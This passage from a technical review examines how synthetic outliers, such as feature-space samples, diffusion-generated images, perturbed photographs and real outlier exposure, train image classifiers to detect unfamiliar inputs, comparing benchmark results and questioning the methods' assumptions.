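The wide axis holds 99% of the variance, so GCOS moves only along the narrow axis and places its outliers 2.4 to 3.0 from the mean. A point 3 from the mean along the wide axis would be in the middle of the class. VOS samples in all directions, so in this example most of its outliers would lie much farther from the mean along the wide axis than along the narrow one.

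With 128 features, the same percentiles are about 155 and 168. To reach these scores, a step along a single axis must be 12.5 to 13 standard deviations long, whereas real features rarely go beyond three in any one direction. A real example reaches the same score by being slightly unusual in many directions at once. The outliers match the most unusual real examples in total score, but a network could easily separate them using that one axis.

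GCOS also replaces the loss. For each pair of a real feature and an outlier, the new loss penalises the network unless the outlier's energy is higher by at least a margin. The program sets this margin from the spread of scores in each batch. Both the formula and the pseudocode for the score omit the minus sign in the definition of energy. This is presumably a misprint, because the loss as printed would train the network to give outliers lower energy than real features.

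### Four datasets for GCOS

The GCOS experiments use four datasets in which the unfamiliar images resemble the training images. In Colored MNIST, each digit has a fixed colour in training and a different one in the unfamiliar images. Stanford Dogs has ten known breeds and five unknown ones. For MVTec, the classifier learns seven kinds of undamaged industrial product and the unfamiliar images show damaged ones. For Retinopathy, the classifier learns five grades of diabetic eye disease and the unfamiliar images show other eye diseases. The table gives the AUROC in per cent, with energy as the score.

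| Training | Colored MNIST | Dogs | MVTec | Retinopathy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 85.60 | 88.35 | 94.86 | 69.74 | 84.64 |
| VOS | 94.71 | 99.25 | 80.37 | 70.52 | 86.21 |
| GCOS | 99.50 | 99.55 | 95.61 | 79.23 | 93.47 |

GCOS had the highest average, ahead of two methods that generate outlier images with a diffusion model. On MVTec, however, VOS scored 80.37, below the untreated network's 94.86, and GCOS beat that network by less than a point. Virtual outliers can therefore make detection worse, and a designer without unfamiliar test images would not know it had happened.

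The advantage of GCOS is less certain than it appears in the table. Over five random seeds, its average AUROC was 92.90 on Colored MNIST, 97.39 on the dogs, 98.71 on MVTec and 76.60 on Retinopathy. Their mean is 91.40, two points below the headline figure and slightly below the 91.97 of the better diffusion method. VOS did better than GCOS on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the standard pair of similar datasets. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, the AUROC was 87.1 for VOS and 82.5 for GCOS, and with the roles reversed it was 76.5 and 72.5.

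Two of the four datasets test for changes in appearance rather than unknown classes, because a recoloured 7 is still a 7 and a scratched bottle is still a bottle. By the convention in *COOkeD*, a classifier should still label both. A factory inspector would want the scratched bottle flagged, but that is a different task from recognising an unknown class.

GCOS can set thresholds with a statistical guarantee. A p-value for a test image is roughly the share of held-out familiar images that are at least as strange. Rejecting images with a p-value below 0.05 limits the share of familiar images rejected to about 5%, but doesn't limit the share of unfamiliar images accepted. With Mahalanobis distance in the loss, this test had an AUROC of 98.9 on Colored MNIST but 50.0, the level of chance, on the dog dataset. The paper suggests that the dog dataset, with 1,394 training images, left too few held-out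 images per class.

### Directions that leave the energy unchanged

The score may fail to separate even a well-placed outlier from familiar data. *FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that the last layer turns the features $h$ into scores by a linear map, $W^{\top}h$. With 128 features and ten classes, at least 118 independent directions, which span the layer's null space, have no effect on any score. If the features of an unfamiliar image differ from those of a familiar one only in these directions, both images have the same energy.

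Suppose there are three features and two classes, and the scores are the first two features. The vectors (5, 0, 0) and (5, 0, 100) are 100 apart but have identical scores, and therefore identical softmax confidence. This problem affects every method that relies on the last layer's output. The Mahalanobis detector avoids it because it works on the features directly.

This is a particular concern for GCOS. If one of its low-variance axes lies in the null space, an outlier placed along that axis has the same energy as the class mean, however far it is from the mean. Training can then separate the two only by changing the last layer so that the axis affects the scores.

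Other directions affect the scores only weakly. The least singular value of $W$ is the length of the smallest change in the scores that a step of length 1 perpendicular to the null space can cause. If it is 0.1, a step of length 10 in the weakest such direction changes the scores by 1. Isaac-Medina and colleagues add to the loss a penalty on the inverse of this value. To shrink the null space, they also insert a linear layer that compresses the features before the last layer.

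The table shows the FPR95, in percent, of a CIFAR-10 classifier with VOS, averaged over five sets of unfamiliar images and five runs.

| Features entering the last layer | Penalty on weak directions | FPR95 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | No | 33.66 | 94.83 |
| 128 | Yes | 33.19 | 94.66 |
| 96 | Yes | 28.22 | 94.74 |
| 10 | No | 37.61 | 91.95 |

On CIFAR-100, the best setting lowered the FPR95 of VOS from 71.01% to 68.57%, a drop about the size of the variation between runs. With outliers from a diffusion model, the drop on CIFAR-100 was larger, from 50.96% to 42.77%, and on 100 ImageNet classes the FPR95 fell from 39.33% to 36.50%.

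The theory doesn't fully explain these results. With 96 features, at least 86 directions still have no effect on the scores, yet this setting worked best. With ten features there may be no null space, but detection was worse than with no changes. Two consecutive linear layers are also equivalent to one, so the original 128 features still have at least 118 directions that don't affect the scores. But VOS now creates its outliers in the compressed space, where a larger share of directions affects the scores. That may explain the gain better than a smaller null space does.

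### Feature outliers and pixel outliers

In *Know Your Space*, Narayanaswamy, Mubarka and colleagues (2023) found that the space in which researchers synthesize samples matters as much as the type of sample. They trained classifiers on ten sets of medical images, including skin lesions, blood cells and tissue slides. Each classifier learned to assign low energy to artificial inliers and high energy to artificial outliers.

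They drew their inliers from the low-density tails of one Gaussian per class in feature space, the same kind of samples that VOS uses as outliers. Their outliers were badly damaged images, made by heavily distorting a training image and shuffling its 16 tiles, or by applying random filters with very large windows.

The unfamiliar images came either from a different source, such as another organ or type of scan, or from classes held out of training. The table shows the AUROC in per cent, averaged over the ten training sets.

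| Method | Different source | Held-out classes |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized ODIN, no outliers | 81.5 | 64.8 |
| VOS, feature outliers | 67.6 | 58.0 |
| Pixel outliers only | 89.8 | 59.9 |
| Feature inliers and pixel outliers | 98.5 | 86.5 |

VOS did worse in both columns than Generalized ODIN, a detection method that doesn't train on outliers. Pixel outliers alone helped with images from a different source, which fits the pattern for noise images. On held-out classes, only the feature inliers brought a large gain. This may be because pulling the tail samples towards low energy helps the network recognise rare members of each known class, so it is less likely to mistake them for a new disease.

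The results show that a rare draw from a class's own Gaussian isn't obviously an outlier. They don't prove that tail samples are always better as inliers, since the pixel outliers also differed between methods. Narayanaswamy and colleagues describe their aim as calibrating detectors, but they mean adjusting the energy so that the detector accepts known classes and rejects others, which is different from the calibration that ECE measures.

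### Prototypes in place of samples

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2025) use no outliers in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Prototypical Outlier Proxy*. They object that synthesizing outliers takes extra computation and that a classifier may overfit to its training outliers, which can't cover every kind of unfamiliar input.

POP relies on the weight vectors of the last layer. In a well-trained network, the features of each class cluster around that class's weight vector, which serves as its prototype. POP fixes the prototypes before training and adds a few extra ones for classes that have no examples.

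The prototypes' positions come from a tree of labels, in which a car is closer to a truck than to a deer. If the lowest branch that two classes share is at height $d$, their prototypes have a cosine similarity of $1/(d+1)$. The extra prototypes get a larger $d$ than any pair of real classes. If the largest $d$ between real classes is 4, for example, their prototypes have a similarity of at least 0.2, and an extra prototype with $d = 5$ has a similarity of 0.17 to each of them.

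Training uses only real images, and the loss penalises confusion between distant classes more than confusion between close ones. The loss treats the extra prototypes like any other class, so the network has to move the images' features away from them.

In a toy test with three CIFAR-10 classes and two features, an ordinary network was about 60% confident at the point where the classes meet. Adding a prototype in the middle reduced this to about 30%. The class probabilities did change, although the extra output also lowers the minimum possible confidence from 33% to 25%.

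Gong and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet for their main tests on CIFAR-10. The table shows FPR95 in per cent, averaged over six collections.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | MNIST | House numbers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 59.89 | 19.22 | 24.22 | 38.79 |
| Energy, no outliers | 72.69 | 15.49 | 30.16 | 49.55 |
| VOS | 56.21 | 21.72 | 59.16 | 45.20 |
| NPOS | 37.32 | 21.61 | 2.54 | 24.23 |
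| POP | 32.19 | 2.96 | 7.72 | 16.53 |

VOS improved on plain energy but was worse on average than plain confidence, whereas Du and colleagues had found it far better than both. The gain from virtual outliers seems to depend heavily on the network and the training recipe. POP had the best average and trained 7.2 times as fast as NPOS. POP's detection score is the largest class score multiplied by the length of the feature vector, so it too gives little information about the probabilities.

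### Calibration error after training on virtual outliers

At least one of these studies does report ECE. Tao and colleagues compared networks trained from scratch with and without the NPOS outlier term, averaging over five random seeds:

| Training data | ECE without outliers (%) | ECE with NPOS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.19 | 4.02 |
| ImageNet-100 | 7.17 | 7.52 |

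Calibration error fell on CIFAR-10, where it was already tiny, and rose on CIFAR-100 by much more than the variation between seeds. On ImageNet-100 it rose by about as much as that variation. Tao and colleagues call calibration comparable overall, which is fair, but training with the outliers greatly improved detection without reliably improving calibration.

The ECE figures for NPOS cover only test images from known classes, so they don't show whether the classifier would give an unfamiliar object, such as a moose, a confidence of 0.9 or 0.3. The MMC on unfamiliar images is needed to measure that.

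## Synthetic images that belong to no class

Because people can't inspect feature outliers by eye, some researchers returned to generating images, but made them realistic. They assume that when a deployed classifier of cats and trucks receives an input from neither class, it will mostly be a photograph of something else, so the classifier should be trained on images of such things.

Like the sunflower photograph, these images are "off-manifold" only in that they should lie off the surfaces of the training classes while staying on the surface of natural photographs. Because they are realistic, they could also accidentally show one of the training classes, such as a cat, which is not a risk with static.

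### Dream-OOD

A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise from images. It makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. In a text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion, vectors computed from a written prompt guide every step.

It is hard to describe in words what lies just outside the class "jellyfish". Du, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dream the Impossible*, replaced the word with a vector. Their method, Dream-OOD, comes from the group that developed VOS and works as follows:

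1. Look up the embedding of each class name, a list of 768 numbers, in Stable Diffusion's text encoder.
2. Train an image encoder so that each photograph's vector points towards the embedding of its own class name. The loss is a softmax over the inner products divided by 0.1. Inner products of 0.8 with "jellyfish" and 0.3 with "ladybug" already give a probability of 0.993 for "jellyfish".
3. Scatter random points around the most isolated photographs' vectors and keep the most remote ones, as in NPOS.
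4. Rescale each point to the length of the name's embedding, put it in place of the name in "A high-quality photo of a …", and let Stable Diffusion generate the image.
5. Train the classifier on the real photographs and 100,000 such images, using the energy loss from VOS.

The variance of the scatter controls how much the images differ from the class. At 0.03 they are still recognisably related to it, and at 0.2 they are too different to help much. Like VOS, the method trains a detection score and does not directly lower the classifier's confidence.

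On CIFAR-100, Dream-OOD had an average FPR95 of 40.3%. Simpler ways of steering the generator did somewhat worse. Averaging the embeddings of two class names gave 43.4%, adding Gaussian noise to the names gave 45.3%, and using the names of other real classes gave 49.9%.

### More precise edges

Dream-OOD's image encoder is separate from Stable Diffusion, so a vector that is unusual for the encoder may still make the generator produce an ordinary jellyfish. *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila, 2024) addresses this with a method called NCIS. For each training image, NCIS starts from the embedding of the class name and adjusts it in three gradient steps so that Stable Diffusion removes noise from that image more accurately. The resulting vectors lie in the generator's own embedding space.

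They then train an invertible network that straightens out each class. Suppose the vectors of one class lie on the parabola $b = a^2$. The map

$$(a, b) \mapsto (b - a^2,\; a)$$

sends every member of the class to a point whose first coordinate is zero. The map also preserves area, so the network can't satisfy its objective by shrinking everything towards zero. Its inverse sends $(0.5, 2)$ to $(2, 4.5)$, which is 0.5 above the parabola. A Gaussian fitted directly to the curve would give high density to points inside the bend, where the class has no members.

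NCIS fits a Gaussian to each straightened class, draws low-density points from it, maps them back and uses them in the prompt. The coordinates that stay near zero play the same role as the low-variance directions in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*. Published examples include a leopard-print boot, generated from the class "leopard", and a green clay hamster.

*BOOD* uses the same separate encoder as Dream-OOD but chooses the vectors differently. It counts how many small steps each training vector needs before its predicted class changes, and selects the 5% that need the fewest. It then moves these just past the class boundary and decodes them into images.

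The table shows the average FPR95 and AUROC as percentages. For CIFAR-100, the unfamiliar images are house numbers, textures and three collections of scenes. For ImageNet-100, they are plants, textures and two collections of scenes.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 80.2 / 76.5 | 48.1 / 90.0 |
| VOS (feature outliers) | 74.0 / 79.5 | 49.0 / 90.0 |
| NPOS (feature outliers) | 46.7 / 85.9 | 44.0 / 89.0 |
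| Dream-OOD | 40.3 / 90.2 | 38.8 / 92.0 |
| NCIS | 10.8 / 97.5 | 33.9 / 93.3 |
| BOOD | 10.7 / 97.4 | 35.4 / 92.4 |

Accuracy on familiar images stayed within about one percentage point of the plain classifier's for all three image generators. Some individual results run opposite to the averages. With ImageNet-100, NPOS misclassified only 9.0% of the textures as familiar, compared with 44.8% to 54.0% for the three image generators.

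The gains over Dream-OOD were about 30 points on CIFAR-100 but only three to five on ImageNet-100. Resizing may explain part of the difference. CIFAR images are 32 × 32 pixels, so the program has to shrink the generated pictures before training. Doorenbos and colleagues changed one component at a time, using 6,400 outliers:

| Embeddings | Model of each class | Resizing | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
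| Dream-OOD's | NPOS sampling | Nearest pixel | 48.8 |
| Dream-OOD's | NPOS sampling | Bilinear (averages neighbouring pixels) | 33.5 |
| Dream-OOD's | Linear | Bilinear | 29.5 |
| Diffusion model's own | Linear | Bilinear | 20.2 |
| Diffusion model's own | Non-linear | Bilinear | 18.6 |
| Diffusion model's own | Non-linear | Random choice of the two | 12.8 |

The two changes in resizing account for 21 of the 36 points, the new embeddings for 9, and the two changes to the model of each class for fewer than 6. Doorenbos and colleagues conclude that the detectors respond more to low-level image statistics than to what the images show.

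In BOOD's experiments on CIFAR-100, adding plain Gaussian noise to the latent vectors instead of crossing a decision boundary gave an FPR95 of 19.0%. Dream-OOD, which also uses Gaussian noise, had an FPR95 of 40.3%. Some of BOOD's advantage therefore probably comes from something other than the decision boundary.

### Altering the training photographs

Regmi, in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, uses no generator. The method, ASCOOD, damages the part of a training photograph that the classifier relies on and leaves the rest mostly intact. If $z_c$ is the score of the correct class for image $x$, the outlier is

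$$x' = x + \alpha\,\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x}$$

with a large $\alpha$. Suppose that an image has two pixels, one on the object and one in the background, and that the score is three times the first plus half the second. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the step adds 0.6 to the object pixel and only 0.1 to the background pixel. The score rises by 1.85 even though the object is now badly distorted. A variant changes only the pixels with the largest gradients.

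Kong and colleagues' off-manifold step lowers the score of the correct class, while Regmi's raises it. Raising the score makes a harder example, because the network becomes more confident in the original class even though the picture no longer shows the object. When Regmi subtracted the gradient instead of adding it, the FPR95 for unknown car models rose from 40.8% to 60.2%.

ASCOOD mainly targets spurious cues. In Waterbirds, a standard test set, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a network can score well by classifying the background. It may then confidently label an empty lake as a waterbird. ASCOOD's outliers keep the lake but destroy the bird, and training on them pushes the network towards a uniform output, so it stops treating the lake alone as evidence of a waterbird. Unrelated photographs used as outliers may not include such lakes.

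The table shows the FPR95 in per cent.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Softmax confidence | VOS | NPOS | ASCOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Familiar background, other content | 60.4 | 57.7 | 42.9 | 11.4 |
| CelebA (portraits) | Familiar background, other content | 56.0 | 54.7 | 54.4 | 42.6 |
| 90 aircraft types | 10 other types | 63.8 | 57.3 | 68.7 | 47.9 |
| 150 car models | 46 other models | 58.2 | 63.2 | 89.1 | 40.8 |
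| CIFAR-100 | Five different collections | 57.5 | 53.3 | 52.1 | 29.9 |

In ImageNet-100 tests against plants, textures and general photographs, ASCOOD had an FPR95 of 23.1%, compared with 36.0% for Dream-OOD. Most of that gap came from textures, and Dream-OOD was slightly better on plants. The CIFAR networks were trained from scratch, but the networks for Waterbirds, CelebA, aircraft and cars were pretrained on ImageNet, so those experiments drew on outside photographs.

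ASCOOD also standardises the features before the last layer by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Every feature vector then has the same length, so the class scores are bounded and confidence can't approach 1 simply because an input is far away.

With standardised features, the uniform target gave a lower FPR95 than the energy loss, by 11 points on aircraft and 18 on cars. With ordinary features, the two losses performed equally on cars, so the advantage depends partly on standardisation. This is probably because a network lowers energy most easily by lengthening its feature vectors, which standardisation prevents.

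The loss printed in the paper, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,U)$, does not match the derivative Regmi gives for it, $q_k - 1/K$, which is the derivative of $\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,q)$. The printed loss is the same as the entropy reward of Kong and colleagues up to a constant. Regmi argues that the features should be standardised because the push from the outliers would otherwise outweigh the push from real images once the network became overconfident. With the printed loss, however, the push from the outliers would almost vanish for very confident outputs.

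A more serious concern is that the gradient comes from the network being trained. If that network relies on the lake, the largest gradients fall on the water. The step then ruins the water and leaves a clear duck with a uniform target, so the network learns the opposite of what was intended. The Waterbirds result suggests that this did not happen often there, perhaps because the pretrained network could already recognise birds. Regmi acknowledges that the method may fail to produce true outliers early in training, and reduces the effect by keeping the classification loss dominant at that stage.

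### Unfamiliar images that resemble the training data

Realistic outliers should help most with near OOD inputs, but the evidence is mixed. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, retested earlier methods on 200 ImageNet classes, with near OOD images from classes that closely resemble those in ImageNet. The table gives the AUROC in per cent.

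| Method | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 83.3 | 90.1 |
| VOS | 82.5 | 91.0 |
| NPOS | 79.4 | 94.5 |
| Dream-OOD | 80.6 | 92.3 |
| SONA | 88.4 | 95.9 |

Dream-OOD did better than plain confidence on images far from the training data, but worse on images near it. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the method starting from random noise, so its images share neither objects nor settings with the training photographs.

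SONA creates synthetic images by editing training photographs. It adds noise to a photograph, then removes it while steering Stable Diffusion away from the image's own class and towards another, for example from "barn" to "airliner". It makes most of the change in the regions where the class name matters most and preserves those where it matters least. A classifier trained on the result has to rely on the object to tell the two pictures apart, because their setting is the same.

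*BOOD* reports a smaller gain on near images. With ImageNet-100 as the training set, its average FPR95 was 64.9%, compared with 67.2% for Dream-OOD, so it still accepted about two in three unfamiliar images as familiar. Reimplementation also adds uncertainty. On SSB-hard, one of these near collections, *BOOD* reports an AUROC of 74.8 for Dream-OOD, while Regmi reports 83.3 with the same training classes. That gap is larger than BOOD's six-point lead over Dream-OOD on SSB-hard.

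### Pictures that still show the known class

Du and colleagues found that averaging the embeddings of two class names usually produces an ordinary picture of a known class, not a hybrid. Adding Gaussian noise to the embedding of one name produced either ordinary members of the class or images unrelated to it. SONA reports the same problem in editing, where too little noise leaves the photograph almost unchanged.

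One BOOD ablation decoded the vectors near the boundary without pushing them across it, so the images presumably still showed the known classes. Training on them as outliers gave an FPR95 of 99.6% and an AUROC of 7.8%, far worse than chance. The detector probably learned to reject pictures of the known classes, and new CIFAR-100 photographs look more like those pictures than house numbers do. Accuracy was still 76.5%, compared with 77.6% for the full method, so anyone monitoring only accuracy would have missed the failure.

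If a share $s$ of the outliers were indistinguishable from real examples, and training used equal numbers of outliers and real examples, the best estimate of the probability that a real example is real would be at most about $1/(1+s)$. This limit would be 0.91 if one outlier in ten were indistinguishable, and 0.67 if one in two were.

It is therefore important to know $s$, but the evidence is mainly example pictures, and none of these experiments relies on counts by human raters. *BOOD* concedes that classification errors on unseen vectors can make the program wrong about whether it has crossed a boundary.

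*Generalize or Detect?* (2024), from a related field, does filter its samples automatically. It generates unfamiliar objects inside scenes to train segmentation models, which label every pixel. If the generator produces no object or one from a known category, the program discards the picture and generates another. It also discards objects about which a pretrained segmentation model is very certain, since these are probably known objects. However, this second check also removes unfamiliar objects that the model confidently mistakes for known ones, which are the examples that training needs.

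### What the generator already knows

Du and colleagues describe Dream-OOD as needing only the training images and class names, but it also relies on Stable Diffusion, which learned from five billion captioned web images. The unfamiliar test images show plants, rooms, landscapes and textures, all common subjects online, so Stable Diffusion almost certainly learned from similar pictures and possibly from some of the same ones. VOS and NPOS had no such source. Comparing them with Dream-OOD therefore mixes the effect of how outliers are chosen with the effect of using a model trained on web images.

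Some evidence suggests that access to a generator trained on web images is not enough on its own. When Du and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with the names of the 900 ImageNet classes outside ImageNet-100, the classifier's AUROC was 87.8%, below the 90.0% for plain confidence. Dream-OOD, NCIS and BOOD share the same generator, so its training data can't explain the differences between them. SONA's near AUROC changed little with the source of its prompts. It was 88.4 with names from the other 800 ImageNet classes and 87.3 with prompts from LAION, the web collection used to train Stable Diffusion.

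Neither comparison shows how well the methods would work on images unlike any the generator was trained on, such as a scan showing an unknown disease. Doorenbos and colleagues say that Stable Diffusion's fixed image decoder limits their method in fields such as medical imaging, and *BOOD* warns of weaker results when the data differ greatly from the generator's training images.

Generating the images also takes a lot of computing time. On ImageNet-100, Dream-OOD took about 27 hours (8.2 to train the encoder, 10.1 to generate the images and 8.5 to train the classifier), while VOS took 8.2 hours. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100, NCIS needed about 13 hours on eight A100 processors to compute the embeddings alone, although using fewer images reduced performance only slightly. ASCOOD needs only an extra gradient calculation for each batch. None of the methods has to run a generator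 after training.

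## Do synthetic samples stand in for real unfamiliar inputs?

The six kinds of sample differ in where they lie and in what the classifier learns from them.

| Samples | Where they lie | What the classifier learns there | What researchers measured | Where the gain appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise images | Far from any photograph | Low confidence | MMC, AUROC, FPR95 | Far data, on some datasets |
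| GAN and autoencoder images | Edge of the data, in pixels | Uniform output or a reject class | FPR95, AUROC, some ECE | Far data, mixed on near |
| Blends of examples | Between training examples | A blend of two labels | Accuracy, ECE, AUROC | Disputed for mixup; both for RegMixup, mostly far |
| Shifted text embeddings | Next to a real document | High entropy | ECE, NBAUCC | Both, much more on far |
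| Feature outliers | Rim of each class, in feature space | High energy | AUROC, FPR95, rarely ECE | Far data, mixed on near |
| Synthetic photographs | Just outside a class, among natural images | High energy or a uniform output | FPR95, AUROC | Far data, near for some methods |

Expecting these samples to prepare a classifier for deployment requires three assumptions. The first is that the samples lie off the data manifold. The second is that real unfamiliar inputs lie where the samples do, or that the classifier's low confidence on the samples extends to them. The third is that the benchmarks measure whether the second assumption holds.

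### Off which manifold?

The synthetic samples that are most clearly off the data manifold are also the least like the inputs a deployed classifier will receive. Random pixels are certainly off the manifold of photographs, and shifted word embeddings correspond to no text. Other samples are less clearly off the manifold. Blends of similar images stay close to real ones, VOS draws its outliers from the tails of the classes' own distributions, and synthetic photographs are meant to stay among natural images.

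Sampling off the manifold may also be the wrong goal, because a network can place an unfamiliar input on the manifold of a known class. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and then gave it photographs of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537. Telling cats from airplanes and trucks doesn't require any feature that separates cats from dogs, so the network had not learned one. A synthetic outlier placed away from the cat cluster in that feature space would therefore also be far from the dogs' features.

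### Outlier exposure

The most direct way to test synthetic samples is to compare them with real ones. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used the uniform-target loss of Lee and colleagues but took the outliers from large collections of real data. The outliers were Wikipedia sentences for text classifiers and web photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images for CIFAR classifiers, excluding every image that also appears in CIFAR. The researchers added these outliers by continuing to train a finished classifier, for ten passes on images and two on text. They chose the weight of the outlier term on separate validation data, so the test data stayed unknown.

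The table shows the AUROC in per cent, averaged over many unfamiliar test sets.

| Trained on | Plain confidence | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1 | 87.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 64.9 | 92.2 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 82.7 | 97.7 |
| SST (film reviews) | 61.6 | 89.3 |

Training a classifier to have low confidence on one kind of outlier can evidently lower its confidence on very different kinds. A house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers also became better at detecting emojis, which look nothing like the photographs.

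Artificial outliers did much worse in the same study. When Hendrycks and colleagues used noise-distorted images as outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new kinds of input. They also ran the public code for the GAN method of Lee and colleagues with its default settings, using one network for all the test sets. The GAN samples raised the AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 67.2% to 69.3% on CIFAR-100. Training the same networks further on real photographs raised it to 97.2% and 77.9%. Lee and colleagues had reported larger gains from their method, probably in part because they tuned it on images from each unfamiliar dataset, although the networks also differed.

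The variety of training outliers seems to matter more than their number. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with ten CIFAR-100 classes as outliers scored 78.5% on AUPR, a detection measure that takes into account how rare the outliers are. It scored 85.1% with 30 classes and 85.3% with 50. Using only 50,000 of the web photographs barely reduced detection performance. A generator that produces only a narrow range of images, as GANs often do, lacks the variety that made real outliers effective.

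Closeness to the training data also helped, which partly supports Lee and colleagues. Detection improved significantly when the researchers made the Wikipedia text more like the training text, since otherwise the network could recognise the outliers by superficial cues. But when they gave more weight to difficult outlier images, the classifier got better at the hardest test images and slightly worse at noise.

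Both CIFAR datasets also come from the web collection, so outliers from it generally look like the CIFAR-100 test images even after duplicates are removed. The collection's creators later withdrew it because it contained offensive images, so Bitterwolf and colleagues used OpenImages instead. The change of collection may be why they found only a small gain on CIFAR-100, where Meinke and Hein had found a clear one with the web collection.

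Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) found in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* that detectors combining a generative model, rather than a classifier, with outliers made by perturbing the training data also fail on certain unfamiliar datasets.

### Unknown birds and aircraft

Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) found in *Mixture Outlier Exposure* that real outliers also have limits when classes differ only in detail. They built four tests from collections of aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds. Each classifier learned 90 to 200 classes from one collection, and they held back 12 to 55 others from the same collection as near OOD inputs. Images from the other three collections served as far OOD inputs. The outliers were web photographs, from which they had removed about 491,000 pictures of aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds.

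The table gives the percentage-point change, relative to plain confidence, in the share of unfamiliar images rejected when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar images. MixOE is the paper's own method, shown here in the version that pastes a piece of one image into another.

| Trained on | Far, outlier exposure | Far, MixOE | Near, outlier exposure | Near, MixOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | +27.6 | +28.0 | −1.3 | +8.0 |
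| Cars | +12.5 | +12.5 | −3.6 | +12.8 |
| Butterflies | +4.9 | +5.4 | −1.8 | +7.4 |
| Birds | +29.3 | +23.2 | −1.0 | +4.3 |

Outlier exposure helped on far data and slightly hurt on near data every time. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues plotted the features of all the images in two dimensions. The far images occupied a compact area surrounded by the training outliers, even though the outliers included no cars, birds, butterflies or aircraft. The held-out classes spread over a much wider area, and many of their images lay beside or inside the clusters of known classes, where there were no training outliers.

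MixOE fills that area by blending real images with outliers. A blend that is a share $\lambda$ training image has the label

$$\tilde y = \lambda\, y_{in} + (1-\lambda)\,U$$

where $U$ is the uniform distribution. With ten classes, the target confidence is 0.91 for a blend that is 90% bird, 0.55 for an even blend and 0.19 for one that is 10% bird. This avoids the contradiction of a uniform target or reject label on an image that is almost entirely a known bird. Accuracy on ordinary test images also rose by about one point.

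Blending training images with each other, without outside data, also improved detection of near out-of-distribution inputs, though by less, and rarely helped with far ones. Blends may therefore be better stand-ins for unknown relatives of the training classes than for unrelated inputs. However, adding ordinary blends and ordinary outlier exposure to the same loss reduced accuracy by up to 10%. The researchers attribute this to manifold intrusion, because blends and outliers with different labels had nearly the same features.

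Even the improved detector is weak on unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data. Across the three random splits of the bird classes, it rejected only 25% to 28% of the images of unknown birds.

### The outliers matter more than the loss

Bitterwolf and colleagues compared the uniform target, the reject class, an energy loss and a yes-or-no detector trained to tell real examples from outliers. In the ideal case, the reject probability, the energy loss and the detector all rank inputs by $\pi(x)$ alone, the probability that $x$ is a real example and not a training outlier. With the uniform target, confidence also depends on how strongly the classifier favors one class.

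The VOS loss fits the same pattern. Minimising it separately at each feature vector gives $\phi = \log(p_{out}/p_{in})$, which is another way of writing $\pi$, with densities over features instead of images.

As a made-up example, take a ten-class classifier that would call a photograph of a dog a cat with a probability of 0.9. Three sets of training outliers lead to three different confidences under the uniform target:

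| Training outliers | $\pi$ for the dog | Best confidence in "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.999 | 0.90 |
| Photographs of rooms and landscapes | 0.7 | 0.66 |
| Photographs of other animals | 0.2 | 0.26 |

The loss is the same in all three rows. A designer who trains on static is treating the dog as a familiar input, perhaps without realizing it.

Their experiments on CIFAR-100 show how badly this can fail. The table gives FPR95 in per cent, with OpenImages photographs as the training outliers. A detector whose output didn't depend on the image would score 95.

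| Method | Classrooms | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 78.3 | 75.5 | 80.6 |
| Uniform target | 0.0 | 47.4 | 84.6 |
| Energy loss | 0.0 | 39.5 | 92.8 |
| Reject probability | 0.0 | 11.6 | 93.9 |
| Separate yes-or-no detector | 0.0 | 14.3 | 96.5 |

Every method that trained on outliers detected classroom images perfectly but did worse than plain confidence on CIFAR-10. The methods that rely on $\pi$ alone were close to chance on CIFAR-10, because its photographs look much more like CIFAR-100 than like OpenImages. The uniform target fell behind plain confidence the least because it still uses the classifier's predictions.

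One result supports training on outlier images. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier and a yes-or-no outlier detector in one network, with shared layers and separate outputs. The classifier's loss contained no outliers, yet the average FPR95 of its confidence fell from 53.0% to 29.3%, apparently because the outliers changed the shared features. The same arrangement brought almost no gain on CIFAR-100. Outliers added at the last layer, as in VOS, cannot directly change the features in this way.

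### What can be learned from familiar data alone

An outlier detector ranks images by how familiar they seem. If someone can choose any distribution of outliers, they can pick images that the detector ranks as more familiar than 90% of the familiar ones. The AUROC is then at most 0.1, far worse than guessing, which gives 0.5. No detector can beat chance against every outlier distribution, so any claim of success depends on an assumption about which outliers will turn up.

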